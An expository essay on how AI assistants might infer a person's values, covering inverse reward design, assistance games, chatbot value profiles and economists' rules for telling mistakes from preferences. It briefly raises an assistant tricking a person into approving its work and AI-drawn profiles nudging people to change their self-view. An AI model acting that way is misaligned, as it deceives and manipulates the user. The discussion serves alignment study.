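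These experiments used simulated designers. The method also requires the observer's list of possible reward functions to include something close to the true one, and it assumes that the designer's errors are random. A cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would drive round an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the main remedy to be asking the designer further questions.

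Later researchers took up this suggestion. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer compare possible reward functions, choosing the comparisons that should be most informative. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) asks the designer new questions as the machine enters new surroundings, and has the machine plan cautiously until it has learned more. Both still rely on the designer to recognise which reward function is better.

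### When the reason came afterwards

Inverse reward design works best when someone states a goal in order to bring something about. *Active Inverse Reward Design* assumes that the designer knows her true reward function at least implicitly. But a reason given after the fact may have no connection to what the person values. For example, if the assistant asks the woman why she enrolled, she may give a reason only because it sounds plausible.

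Suppose she answers that she wanted to learn. If 90% of people who value learning would say this, and 10% of people who value only the certificate, the answer counts 9 to 1 in favour of learning. Now suppose that half of all such answers are independent of the person's values, and that these answers mention learning half the time. The two probabilities become

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7, and
0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3,

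so the same answer counts only 7 to 3. An assistant that began with even odds would be 70% confident instead of 90%.

People who make up a reason probably favour one that sounds good. If every invented answer mentioned learning, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.55, and that answer would count less than 2 to 1. But if she said she only wanted the certificate, her answer would still count the full 9 to 1, because nobody would have invented it. An observer should therefore discount flattering reasons more than embarrassing ones. The father who drives his daughter to tennis tournaments gives little evidence by saying he does it for her happiness, but he would give strong evidence by admitting that he liked the other parents' admiration.

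The observer could also reduce the odds from 9:1 to 7:3 by lowering β in the Boltzmann formula. But this would weaken the evidence from flattering and embarrassing answers equally, so it would miss the difference between them, which matters most here.

One half is only an illustration, and the right figure is hard to find. In the choice blindness experiments, invented reasons sounded much like ordinary ones, so an observer can't tell by listening how many reasons are invented and has to use an estimate from experiments on other people making other choices.

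Asking the woman again may not help either, because she may repeat the story she settled on the first time. In that case her answers favour learning by 7 to 3, however often she gives them. Two answers in favour of learning would raise the ratio to 49 to 9, or more than 5 to 1, only if she composed the second independently of the first.

### Combining reports, corrections and choices

An assistant has more to go on than her words. She also changes its plans, ignores some reminders and spends money on the course. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula can cover nearly all such evidence. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even if the person never thought of it as one. To interpret it, the machine needs to know what else she could have done and what each option would have led the machine to do. If ψ(c)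 is the behaviour that would follow from option c, the probability that she chooses c is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′. The table applies their scheme to the evening course.

| What she does | What else she could have done | What the assistant compares |
|---|---|---|
| Switches off its study plan halfway | Leave it running | Stopping there and carrying on |
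| Moves a session from Tuesday to Saturday | Make any other change | The new timetable and the other possible ones |
| Writes "not on Tuesdays" | Write any other instruction | Timetables that fit each instruction |
| States a goal | State a different goal | What it would do with each goal |
| Marks a session as bad | Mark it as good | The session and the one she had expected |

What her behaviour shows about her values can depend on the options she had. A timetable with no study at all would satisfy "not on Tuesdays", but if she had wanted that, she would probably have told the assistant to stop. The assistant can also be wrong about which options she knows she has. If she doesn't know that she can switch off the reminders, leaving them on does not mean she approves of them.

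Jeon and colleagues also extend the idea to traces that people leave behind, such as a row of shoes by the door, which suggests that someone wanted them tidy. They treat the type of feedback as evidence too, because a person who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it probably thinks its plan was very bad.

To combine several pieces of evidence, the machine multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the woman says she wants to learn, puts back a study session that the assistant had cancelled, and buys an expensive textbook. If each of these has a probability of 0.75 when she values learning and 0.25 when she does not, each is evidence that she values learning by a ratio of 3 to 1, and the three together give a ratio of 27 to 1.

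Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward function is fixed. They would not be if she were eager to look studious, to the assistant or to herself, because she might then do all three whatever she valued. If there is an even chance of this, the probability of seeing all three is

0.5 × 0.75³ + 0.5 = 0.71 if she values learning, and
0.5 × 0.25³ + 0.5 = 0.51 if she does not.

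The three signals together now count 1.4 to 1, the same as any one of them alone. Ten in a row would count for almost nothing, because most people who were not trying to look studious would have done something else by then.

Collecting more evidence of the same kind therefore doesn't remove an error that runs through all of it. The assistant needs a kind of evidence that the same motive would not distort, such as whether she keeps reading about the subject after the course ends and nobody is asking. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

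### Assistance games

Reward-rational choice covers how a machine should interpret what a person does, but leaves open what it should do while it is still unsure. Researchers study this question with assistance games, which Alan Fern and colleagues described in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016 under different names. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward,

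R(s, a_person, a_assistant; θ),

where s is the situation, the two a's are their actions, and θ stands for the goal. The person knows θ from the start. The assistant begins with only a probability for each possible θ and has to learn the rest from what the person does. Both want the discounted total of R to be as large as possible. The assistant has a reason to ask questions or wait when a wrong guess would be costly, and gains nothing by tricking the person into approving of its work, because its reward depends on θ and not on her approval.

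Assistance games are hard to solve, and until recently researchers had studied only small ones with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in a version of the building game Minecraft. The human player can see the plan of a house, drawn from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, but the assistant cannot. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each mistake subtracts 1.

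An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because early in training it didn't know the plan and mostly placed blocks wrongly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead built a program that learns to predict what the person will do and which actions will earn a reward, then uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. A simulated person working alone finished 71% of an average house in 200 actions. The person and the new assistant together finished 80%, with the person taking only 158 actions.

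The assistant also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself, whereas a program that took the correction literally would have considered only the broken block.

Laidlaw and colleagues stress that the results depend on a good model of how people play. The results also depend on players knowing what they are building. The woman has no plan of the life she wants, so she can't check the assistant's work against one. In 2019 Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a version of the assistance game in which the person does not know at first what she likes and finds out by trying things. But even that person recognises a good result when she gets it, which the father and the man who walked home past the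 market did not reliably do. An assistance game can handle a goal that the assistant doesn't know, but the problem is harder when the person doesn't know it either.

### A profile drawn from casual conversation

Another way to help someone unsure of her values is to infer them and show her the result. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested how people react to this. Twenty people chatted for about a month with Day, a chatbot that played a friend. Its instructions did not mention values. Participants each sent it 159 messages on average, about work, food, games and family.

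Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire by Shalom Schwartz, which uses 57 questions to measure 19 broad values, or guiding aims, such as achievement, tradition and security. It does not separate what a person wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means. An AI model read each person's chats, answered the same questions on that person's behalf and gave reasons for its answers. The researchers then interviewed the participants about the results. The method is called the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT).

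The model's answers matched the participants' answers exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point, on a scale from 1 to 6, 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would come within one point 44% of the time, and always choosing a number near the middle could do better. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued making their own decisions and to underestimate how much they valued tradition. It also read too much into small details, such as when it used one participant's mention of a cheap but good kebab as evidence that he did not care about wealth.

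Participants then saw two charts of their values without knowing which was which. Fifteen preferred the chart based on their own answers and five preferred the model's. By the end, 13 of the 20 thought AI can understand human values.

The model also answered open questions in each participant's voice, and the participants rated how much each answer sounded like them. On questions the participants had written themselves, answers based on their chats scored 4.83 out of 6, compared with 3.70 for answers based on random values and 2.27 for answers designed to be their opposite. So the chats contained information about the person, though people also thought the answers based on random values sounded fairly like them.

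The comparison with the questionnaire cannot show which account of a person's values is right, because the questionnaire is itself a self-report. Some disagreements were the participants' own errors. One woman found she had misread several questions, and a Korean participant thought people from her country tend to choose answers near the middle. The study was also small. Its participants were 23 years old on average and came from the researchers' own networks. It took place in 2025, so newer models might do better.

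### Interviews that look for values

The chats with Day revealed values only by accident. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot ask people about their values directly. They define a value as a set of criteria that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, and that matter to the person beyond their usefulness. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects a value. Having a value in this sense is close to caring about something for its own sake, but is tied to particular situations.

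The chatbot that runs the interview avoids broad words such as "honesty" because people mean different things by them. To be honest, one person checks whether he can fully stand behind his words, while another checks whether listeners might take them too strongly. The chatbot asks about real choices and what the person paid attention to, then writes up the answer as a "values card". If someone offers a political slogan, the chatbot asks about that person's own choices.

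Such an interview might distinguish between the two readings of the woman's sentence. If she says that on a good evening she notices a confusing idea becoming clear, she probably values learning. If she says she notices how few chapters are left, it seems more likely that she wants the certificate.

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to combine many people's values into a guide for AI systems. Participants compared pairs of values written on cards and judged which was wiser for a given situation. A value was wiser if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The researchers call the resulting network of judgements a moral graph, and the process moral graph elicitation. A talk about the project, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, suggests finding the most important values for each situation with an algorithm like PageRank, which Google developed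 to rank web pages. The researchers chose not to average people's values, because people live in different circumstances and their values can improve as they learn.

A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the process on three deliberately divisive questions, including how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if other people had not judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves often ranked highest, although nobody had identified these women as experts.

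These figures measure whether people accept the result, which matters if it will guide a system that affects everyone. They are weaker evidence that the cards are accurate. In the interview, people report what they noticed. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people can often do this, but people may not know whether what they noticed affected their choice. The father could sincerely say that he looks for his daughter's smile, even if it didn't affect his choice. A chatbot would then produce a card about her happiness, and he would feel well represented.

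Participants also said that they left with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They would feel this whether they had put into words something they had long cared about or had formed a view during the interview, as the resident did when the council asked him about the wetland.

### When people grow into their profile

Yun and colleagues saw people change their minds about themselves. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and its explanation, written in his voice, was that he did not really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. "I just don't think about it." The model's rating wrongly treated his silence as a lack of concern, yet it led him to doubt his own answer, which may have been right.

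Another participant had given caring for nature a 5, while the model gave it a 2 for her. She accepted the lower score as fair because she did little for nature. But a person can care about something and still fail to act on it, as may be true of the woman who spends her evenings on the sofa.

People easily accept descriptions of themselves. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students what they believed were individual personality profiles. All of them received the same text, and they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Unlike Forer's text, the AI model's explanations cited things the participants had said, which made them more persuasive in at least that respect. The model also wrote them in the first person, so people read the arguments as if they were their own.

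A change like this could last, as changes did when Strandberg and colleagues reversed people's political answers. Asking someone to explain why her profile fits could strengthen it. Yun and colleagues did not measure whether their participants' new views lasted, and some of the changes may have been improvements. However, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations made people more accepting of the model's results.

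The danger is greatest when the assistant goes on learning from the person afterwards. Suppose the woman often writes about money, so the assistant tells her that security matters more to her than learning. She finds this plausible, starts to describe herself that way and drops the course. Her words and behaviour now fit the profile, and if the assistant counts them as new evidence, it will become more confident whether or not it was right to begin with.

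As safeguards, Yun and colleagues suggest that a system could ask people what they think before it gives its own view, present reasons against its conclusion as well as for it, and link each claim to the messages it came from. Asking first would also protect the evidence in the woman's case, because the profile cannot influence what she writes about her values before she sees it. The assistant should give her later agreement much less weight, since she might have agreed with a different profile too.

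## Assumptions that separate a value from a mistake

Even if the assistant asks the woman for her own view first and gives little weight to her later agreement, it still has to interpret ordinary conflicts in what she does. On Sunday, when she is rested, she plans to study on Tuesday evening, but after a heavy day of work on Tuesday she spends the evening on the sofa. The evening may have been a mistake, the plan may have been, or there may be nothing about her that settles the matter. The impossibility theorem implies that no record of her behaviour will decide this, so somebody has to add a normative assumption. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several, and they lead to different conclusions about Tuesday.

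### Judgements that people share

Armstrong, who helped prove the theorem, is fairly optimistic about getting around it. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he returns to the poker player who may want to win money or may want to flatter Bob by losing. Anyone who knew her could soon tell which from how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she confesses to her friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. The theorem still allows for a woman who wants Bob but acts in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. People ignore this possibility because no one they know is like that. Armstrong proposes to identify the assumptions people already use to interpret each other and build them into the machine. A choice would then count as a mistake if people would ordinarily judge it to be one.

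This rule easily excludes the reversed explanation, since hardly anyone would believe that the woman wants to fail her course and is studying by mistake. What she did on Tuesday is harder to judge, because some people would call it a lapse and others a sensible rest.

Armstrong accepts that people's judgements vary but says they agree far more than chance would produce. Some of the variation is systematic. In 1984 the psychologist Joan Miller compared how Americans and Hindus in India explained other people's behaviour. In one story, a lawyer took an injured motorcycle passenger to hospital and went to court without waiting to hear how serious the injury was, and the passenger died. One American participant called the lawyer irresponsible, while one Indian participant said it was his duty to be in court. American adults generally referred more to character and Indian adults more to circumstances.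 Young children in the two countries differed much less, so people probably learn these habits as they grow up. A machine that learned from the American adults might attribute the woman's behaviour on Tuesday to weak will, while one that learned from the Indian adults might attribute it to her workload.

The order of questions also affects people's answers. In 2011 Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely studied a story about a company chairman who cares only about profit and knowingly harms the environment. People's level of agreement that he harmed it intentionally depended on whether they had already read a matching story with a good side effect. A programmer who collected such judgements would have to decide which order gave the right ones.

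Readers of Armstrong's essay raised a more basic objection, that the assumptions in people's heads are no easier to identify than their values. Armstrong agreed, but he thinks an observer who could look inside the brain could identify both. People imagine situations and label parts of them as better or worse, and he would construct their values from these labels. But a brain also contains models of other people. If the woman pictures her mother's delight at the certificate, the observer would have to know whether the label "good" was her own or part of her model of her mother. Armstrong admits he has no full definition yet, and nobody can read such labels from a brain today.

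Shared judgements can also be wrong, as they were in Nisbett and Wilson's job-applicant study. One reader objected that a machine should not copy his first opinion of someone's values if he would change it after more thought. Armstrong replied by asking what it means for the person to "actually" have the values the reader would settle on later. In his view, the way people model each other is part of what defines a value. He would still use people's wishes about their own values, and broad hopes such as a happy life for everyone, to correct their judgements of the moment.

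### Detecting insincere claims

In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests another way to use what people have in common. Someone who claims a value she lacks may hesitate or grimace, much as she would when lying about a fact. Developers could train a program to recognise lies about facts, where they can check the truth, and then run it on statements about values. This assumes that the two kinds of lying look alike.

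Such a program might reveal that the woman told the assistant she wanted to finish the course only because it seemed the polite answer. But a reader pointed out that most people who claim values they don't live by believe what they say. The father at the tennis tournaments would pass the test, as would a participant who sincerely defended a photograph she had not chosen. The method could usefully remove deliberate lies from the evidence, but it would leave the errors that people cannot report. It would also reveal little about trade-offs, such as how many evenings the woman would give up to finish the course if she sincerely wants to.

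### Discarding suspect choices

Economists who advise on policy need to know what would make people better off, so inconsistent choices are a problem for them as well. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a rule that relies on choices without explaining them. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if she never chooses y when x is available. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as an anchor, a default option or the time of the choice, which may affect what she chooses but should not matter to someone deciding on her behalf. If her choice between x and y changes with these conditions, the rule ranks neither above the other.

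On Sunday the woman chose to study, and on Tuesday she chose to rest, so the rule gives no ranking. One could argue for Sunday's choice because she was not yet tempted, or for Tuesday's because only someone who is tired knows what rest is worth. Bernheim and Rangel think choices cannot settle this. Asking her on Sunday which choice to honour does not help, because she would answer from the same position in which she made the plan. Asking which of her answers to honour raises the same problem again, with no natural place to stop.

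There may also be no conflict to resolve. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of what a person experiences, not as an ancillary condition, so eating an apple when hungry and eating one when full are different options. By the same reasoning, studying while exhausted and studying while rested are different options. If the woman had a normal Tuesday in mind when she planned to study, she did not choose to study while exhausted.

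To make the rule rank more options, Bernheim and Rangel would discard suspect choices, in which the person misunderstood her options, perhaps because her attention was too narrow, her memory failed, or she forecast the consequences wrongly. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that her sound choices contradict. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of a car, which isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit.

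The woman's evening of rest counts as evidence of what she values if she knew everything relevant, but it is suspect if she rested because she thought an assignment due on Wednesday was due on Friday. Whether fatigue also makes it suspect depends on how fatigue affects her. Heavy days might leave her unable to think as far ahead as the exam, so that she fails to see her options properly, or they might only make studying more unpleasant, in which case the evening still counts. An advantage of the rule is that psychologists can investigate how fatigue affects foresight without first deciding what she values.

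The rule is still demanding because of the word "never". Even after discarding all her heavy evenings, an observer is left with 7 light evenings on which she studied and 3 on which she rested. To conclude that studying was better for her, the observer would have to dismiss the 3 evenings of rest as noise, which is a further assumption about error.

### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to correcting people's choices to find what they really prefer. They argue that economists who do this imagine a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a shell of poor memory, weak will and faulty attention. These economists assume the inner agent would have a definite preference, but they do not explain how it would think.

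In one experiment, students put a price on a coffee mug. The median was $7.12 among students who had been given the mug and were asked to sell it, and $3.12 among those who chose between the mug and money. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money. It seems irrational for how the choice was presented to more than double the price, but that does not show which price is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, and a perfect memory that holds every published fact. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is worth more to him. If they don't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking the one at the front, as Joe does. A perfected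 version of the woman might likewise know everything about her course and her tiredness and still have no decisive reason to study or rest on Tuesday, in which case removing her errors would not reveal a preference.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity, because ranking the options by price does not depend on the customer's state of mind. Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. Bernheim (2021) also answers the criticism, in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden reports Bernheim's defence that his rule corrects only errors of fact or logic and leaves alone people's judgements about what matters to them.

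Sugden grants that this works in simple cases. For example, Norma picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas. It contains pears, and she would have picked the red box, which has apples, if she had looked inside, so the red box is better for her. His harder case comes from an experiment that Bernheim ran with two colleagues, in which people valued the same investment under two descriptions. Someone might hear that $10 will grow to $19.67 in ten years, or that it will earn 7% a year in compound interest for ten years. If she does not understand compound interest and values the two differently, the researchers trust her answer to the first description. Sugden objects that both descriptions are equally correct, and that ordinary people may not decide by first working out the final sum and then asking what it is worth to them.

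His objection is weaker if she can say what she expects to receive. Someone who expects $17 has forgotten the interest on the interest, whatever her tastes are. The objection is stronger when there is no false belief to correct. The woman may dread 40 more evenings of her course but accept two evenings a week for 20 weeks, even though she knows they are the same.

### What she would endorse after reflection

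Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework can withstand Sugden's criticism if economists rethink its foundations. As Sugden describes her view, a person's underlying preferences are those she would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from what matters to her now. Philosophers have long defended similar accounts of what is good for a person, and Tan and colleagues consider the idea a partial solution for AI systems, which could aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought harder. On this view, a choice is a mistake if the person would reject it after such reflection. Applying this test to the Tuesday example would mean giving the woman the facts about her exam, her health and her career prospects, and a free weekend to think, then seeing whether she still thought resting was right.

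Her answer could depend on the order in which she considers the same facts. Suppose her pleasure in the subject counts for +2, the friends she no longer sees count for −2, and she gives half weight to anything that goes against the view she has formed so far. If she thinks about the subject first, she ends at 2 − 1 = +1 and keeps the course. If she thinks about her friends first, she ends at −2 + 1 = −1 and drops it.

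Real reflection can be like this. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which moral dilemmas were presented affected professional philosophers' judgements as much as other academics'. The effect was no smaller among people who had to pause and consider other ways of describing the case, or among those who claimed expertise on the issue. These were short questionnaires, and months of thought might make people less sensitive to order. But Sugden doubts that reflection has a fixed starting point, because a person's sense of what matters in life may shift from moment to moment as easily as her choice of snack.

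A defender of reflection could respond by accepting only the conclusions that a person would reach by every reasonable path. Perhaps the woman would always conclude that she loves learning, but her conclusion about whether this course is worth her evenings would depend on the path. The machine could then rely on the first conclusion and treat the second as open. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied to lines of reflection instead of choices, and it may likewise leave the practical question unanswered. It also requires someone to decide which paths are reasonable.

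Tan and colleagues raise a further difficulty, which is that some changes in a person's values do not correct a mistake. People sometimes take up an art to learn to appreciate it. If the woman finishes, she may come to love the subject and be glad that the assistant pushed her. But she may also come to love her free evenings if she drops it, and be glad that the assistant didn't push her. She would endorse the outcome either way, and she need not be better informed in one case than in the other.

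### Inferring values from other values

People can often tell what someone values without ever seeing her choose. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom. He infers this from things that nearly everyone wants, such as good health. Many values rest on more basic ones in this way, so he argues that a machine could infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. (He uses "value" broadly, to include things that people want only as a means.) If o is an outcome that affects other outcomes x₁, x₂ and so on, its total value is

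V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …,

where r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. A rearranged version of his formula for the impact on one outcome x is

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

Suppose a better job would be worth 10 more to the woman than her current one, and she thinks finishing the course would raise her chance of getting it from 20% to 50%. As a means to the job, finishing is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3. If she learned that employers ignore the certificate, that value would fall to 0. If she kept studying, she would probably have another reason, perhaps that she values the course for its own sake.

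The structure also helps to identify mistakes, because a choice that conflicts with the rest of a person's values is more likely to be a mistake. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. An observer who knows that he hates anchovies can guess that he mistook it for tuna. If the woman spent Tuesday's lunch hour applying for jobs that require the certificate, her evening on the sofa looks more like a lapse.

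But the structure does not rule out the reversed explanation, because changing the sign of every r in the formula also changes the sign of every V and leaves the relations between them intact. The observer therefore also has to assume that people mostly pursue what they value, as de Font-Reaulx does. He cites studies suggesting that the brain calculates expected value, but these are weak evidence that all of one person's values are consistent with each other. The people who traded lives against money so differently in two versions of a survey seem not to have had consistent values.

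He also leaves open what a machine should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as the values of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. If the woman wrongly believes that employers want the certificate, finishing is worth 3 by her beliefs and 0 by the true probabilities. The formula does not determine which number an assistant should use, but it does show where the false belief enters, so the assistant could tell her the truth about employers and see what she does.

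### Standards instead of preferences

Tan and colleagues doubt that a person's preferences should be the target at all for an assistant with a broad role. Preferences change, and some are objectionable. They can also have gaps, because people may care about things that they cannot measure on one scale. Someone might be unable to rank life in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty against a secure life in a country without political freedom. Tan and colleagues would model a decision in three steps. The person evaluates the options separately by each value, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then acts. Someone choosing what to do on Tuesday may know how her options compare for learning and for rest, but have no rate at which to exchange one for the other.

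One suggestion for observers who still need to interpret behaviour is to assume resource rationality, which means that people make sensible use of limited time and thought. Under this assumption, habits and shortcuts are ways to save effort, and choices made after long deliberation count for more. If the woman thought for a month before she enrolled and for a few seconds before she lay down on Tuesday, her enrolment is better evidence of what she values.

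Tan and colleagues say that this assumption may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found. It makes the reversed explanation implausible, since nobody saves effort by carefully pursuing the opposite of what she wants. But it works because it is normative, and people can reasonably dispute it. Someone who deliberates for a month also has time to persuade herself that she wants what her family expects. A defender could treat length of thought as only one piece of evidence, but would then have to decide how much it counts.

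Tan and colleagues accept preference learning for narrow tasks such as grocery shopping or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They think a general assistant should instead meet standards appropriate to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. Such standards might require the assistant to remind the woman once about her plan, tell her honestly what she will lose by missing an evening, and accept her answer. It could do this without deciding whether resting was a mistake.

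Disagreement about what counts as a mistake can return when people write standards for an assistant's conduct. A second reminder would help a procrastinator but annoy someone who needs sleep, so anyone who limits the assistant to one reminder has judged which case is more common or matters more. Still, people with different values often agree about conduct. For example, patients who disagree about what makes life worth living can all want doctors to ask for consent. Agreement about conduct may be easier to reach than agreement about what counts as a mistake.

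### Who chooses, and what follows from disagreement

Developers now usually choose the assumption, sometimes without noticing. If a team trains an assistant on examples of well-spent weeks and someone labels an evening of rest as a failure, the team has assumed that resting on Tuesday was a mistake. Letting users choose would respect their differences, but the woman would probably choose an assumption on a Sunday and might reject it on a Tuesday. A choice made by a public body or negotiated among those affected would be more open to challenge, though it could hardly settle each person's case.

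Two reasonable assumptions can recommend opposite actions. By the earlier estimates, studying is worth 0.85 more than resting after light days and 2.20 less after heavy ones. Suppose one assumption treats the effect of fatigue as an obstacle, so that studying on a heavy evening is still worth 0.85 more to her. The other takes her choices on heavy evenings at face value. If p is the assistant's confidence in the first assumption, getting her to study does more good than harm on average only if

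0.85p > 2.20(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 72%. More evenings of data would not supply p. The calculation also takes for granted that the two numbers are on the same scale. If her choices are more random when she is tired, with β at 0.5 instead of 1, the 2.20 becomes 4.39 and the threshold rises to 84%.

The assistant can avoid the choice when some action is good under both assumptions, such as moving a session to a light evening. Sugden's more general approach is to ask what opportunities people want to have, without judging what is good for them. A 30-year-old can prefer a larger pension to a smaller one without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise or on stray dogs. By this reasoning, the assistant should protect the woman's place on the course, since she can still give it up later. In Sugden's account, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that what matters most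 is the kind of life people are able to have. Sugden answers that he is advising citizens about what is in their interest, not judging their lives from outside. Keeping a place open can also bring fees and a sense of guilt, and somebody has to decide whether the place is worth that.

Sometimes no action is safe under both assumptions. If every evening before Friday's exam follows a heavy day, there is no light evening to use. Bernheim and Rangel recommend checking whether a conclusion changes when a disputed choice is put back into the evidence. The assistant could do this and show the woman both results and the assumption behind each. She might see at once that one of them misdescribes her. If she can't decide, the assistant still has to either press her to study or leave her alone, and leaving her alone until Friday means acting on the second assumption.
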